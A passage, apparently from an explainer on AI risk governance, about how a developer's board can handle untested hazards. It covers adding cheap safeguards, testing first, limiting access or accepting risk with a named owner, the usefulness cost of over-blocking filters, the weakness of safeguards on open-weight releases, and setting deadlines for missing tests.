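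This also shortens the board's discussion. Staff can propose a safeguard for each row where a cheap one exists, so the board only has to consider the severe hazards without one. For each of those, the board chooses whether to test first, limit who can use the model, or accept the risk with a named person responsible.

Precautions have drawbacks that the formula can miss. A filter for chemical weapons will sometimes block a chemistry student's question, and twenty such filters could make a model much less useful even if the formula justifies each one separately. Safeguards also give little protection once a developer has published a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards. A finding of "cannot rule out" is therefore a much stronger reason to delay that kind of release until the hazard has been tested.

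A developer that adds a safeguard as a precaution should also set a date for the missing test. Without a date, the hazard can stay "listed but untested" from release to release, and nobody learns whether the safeguard was necessary or strong enough.
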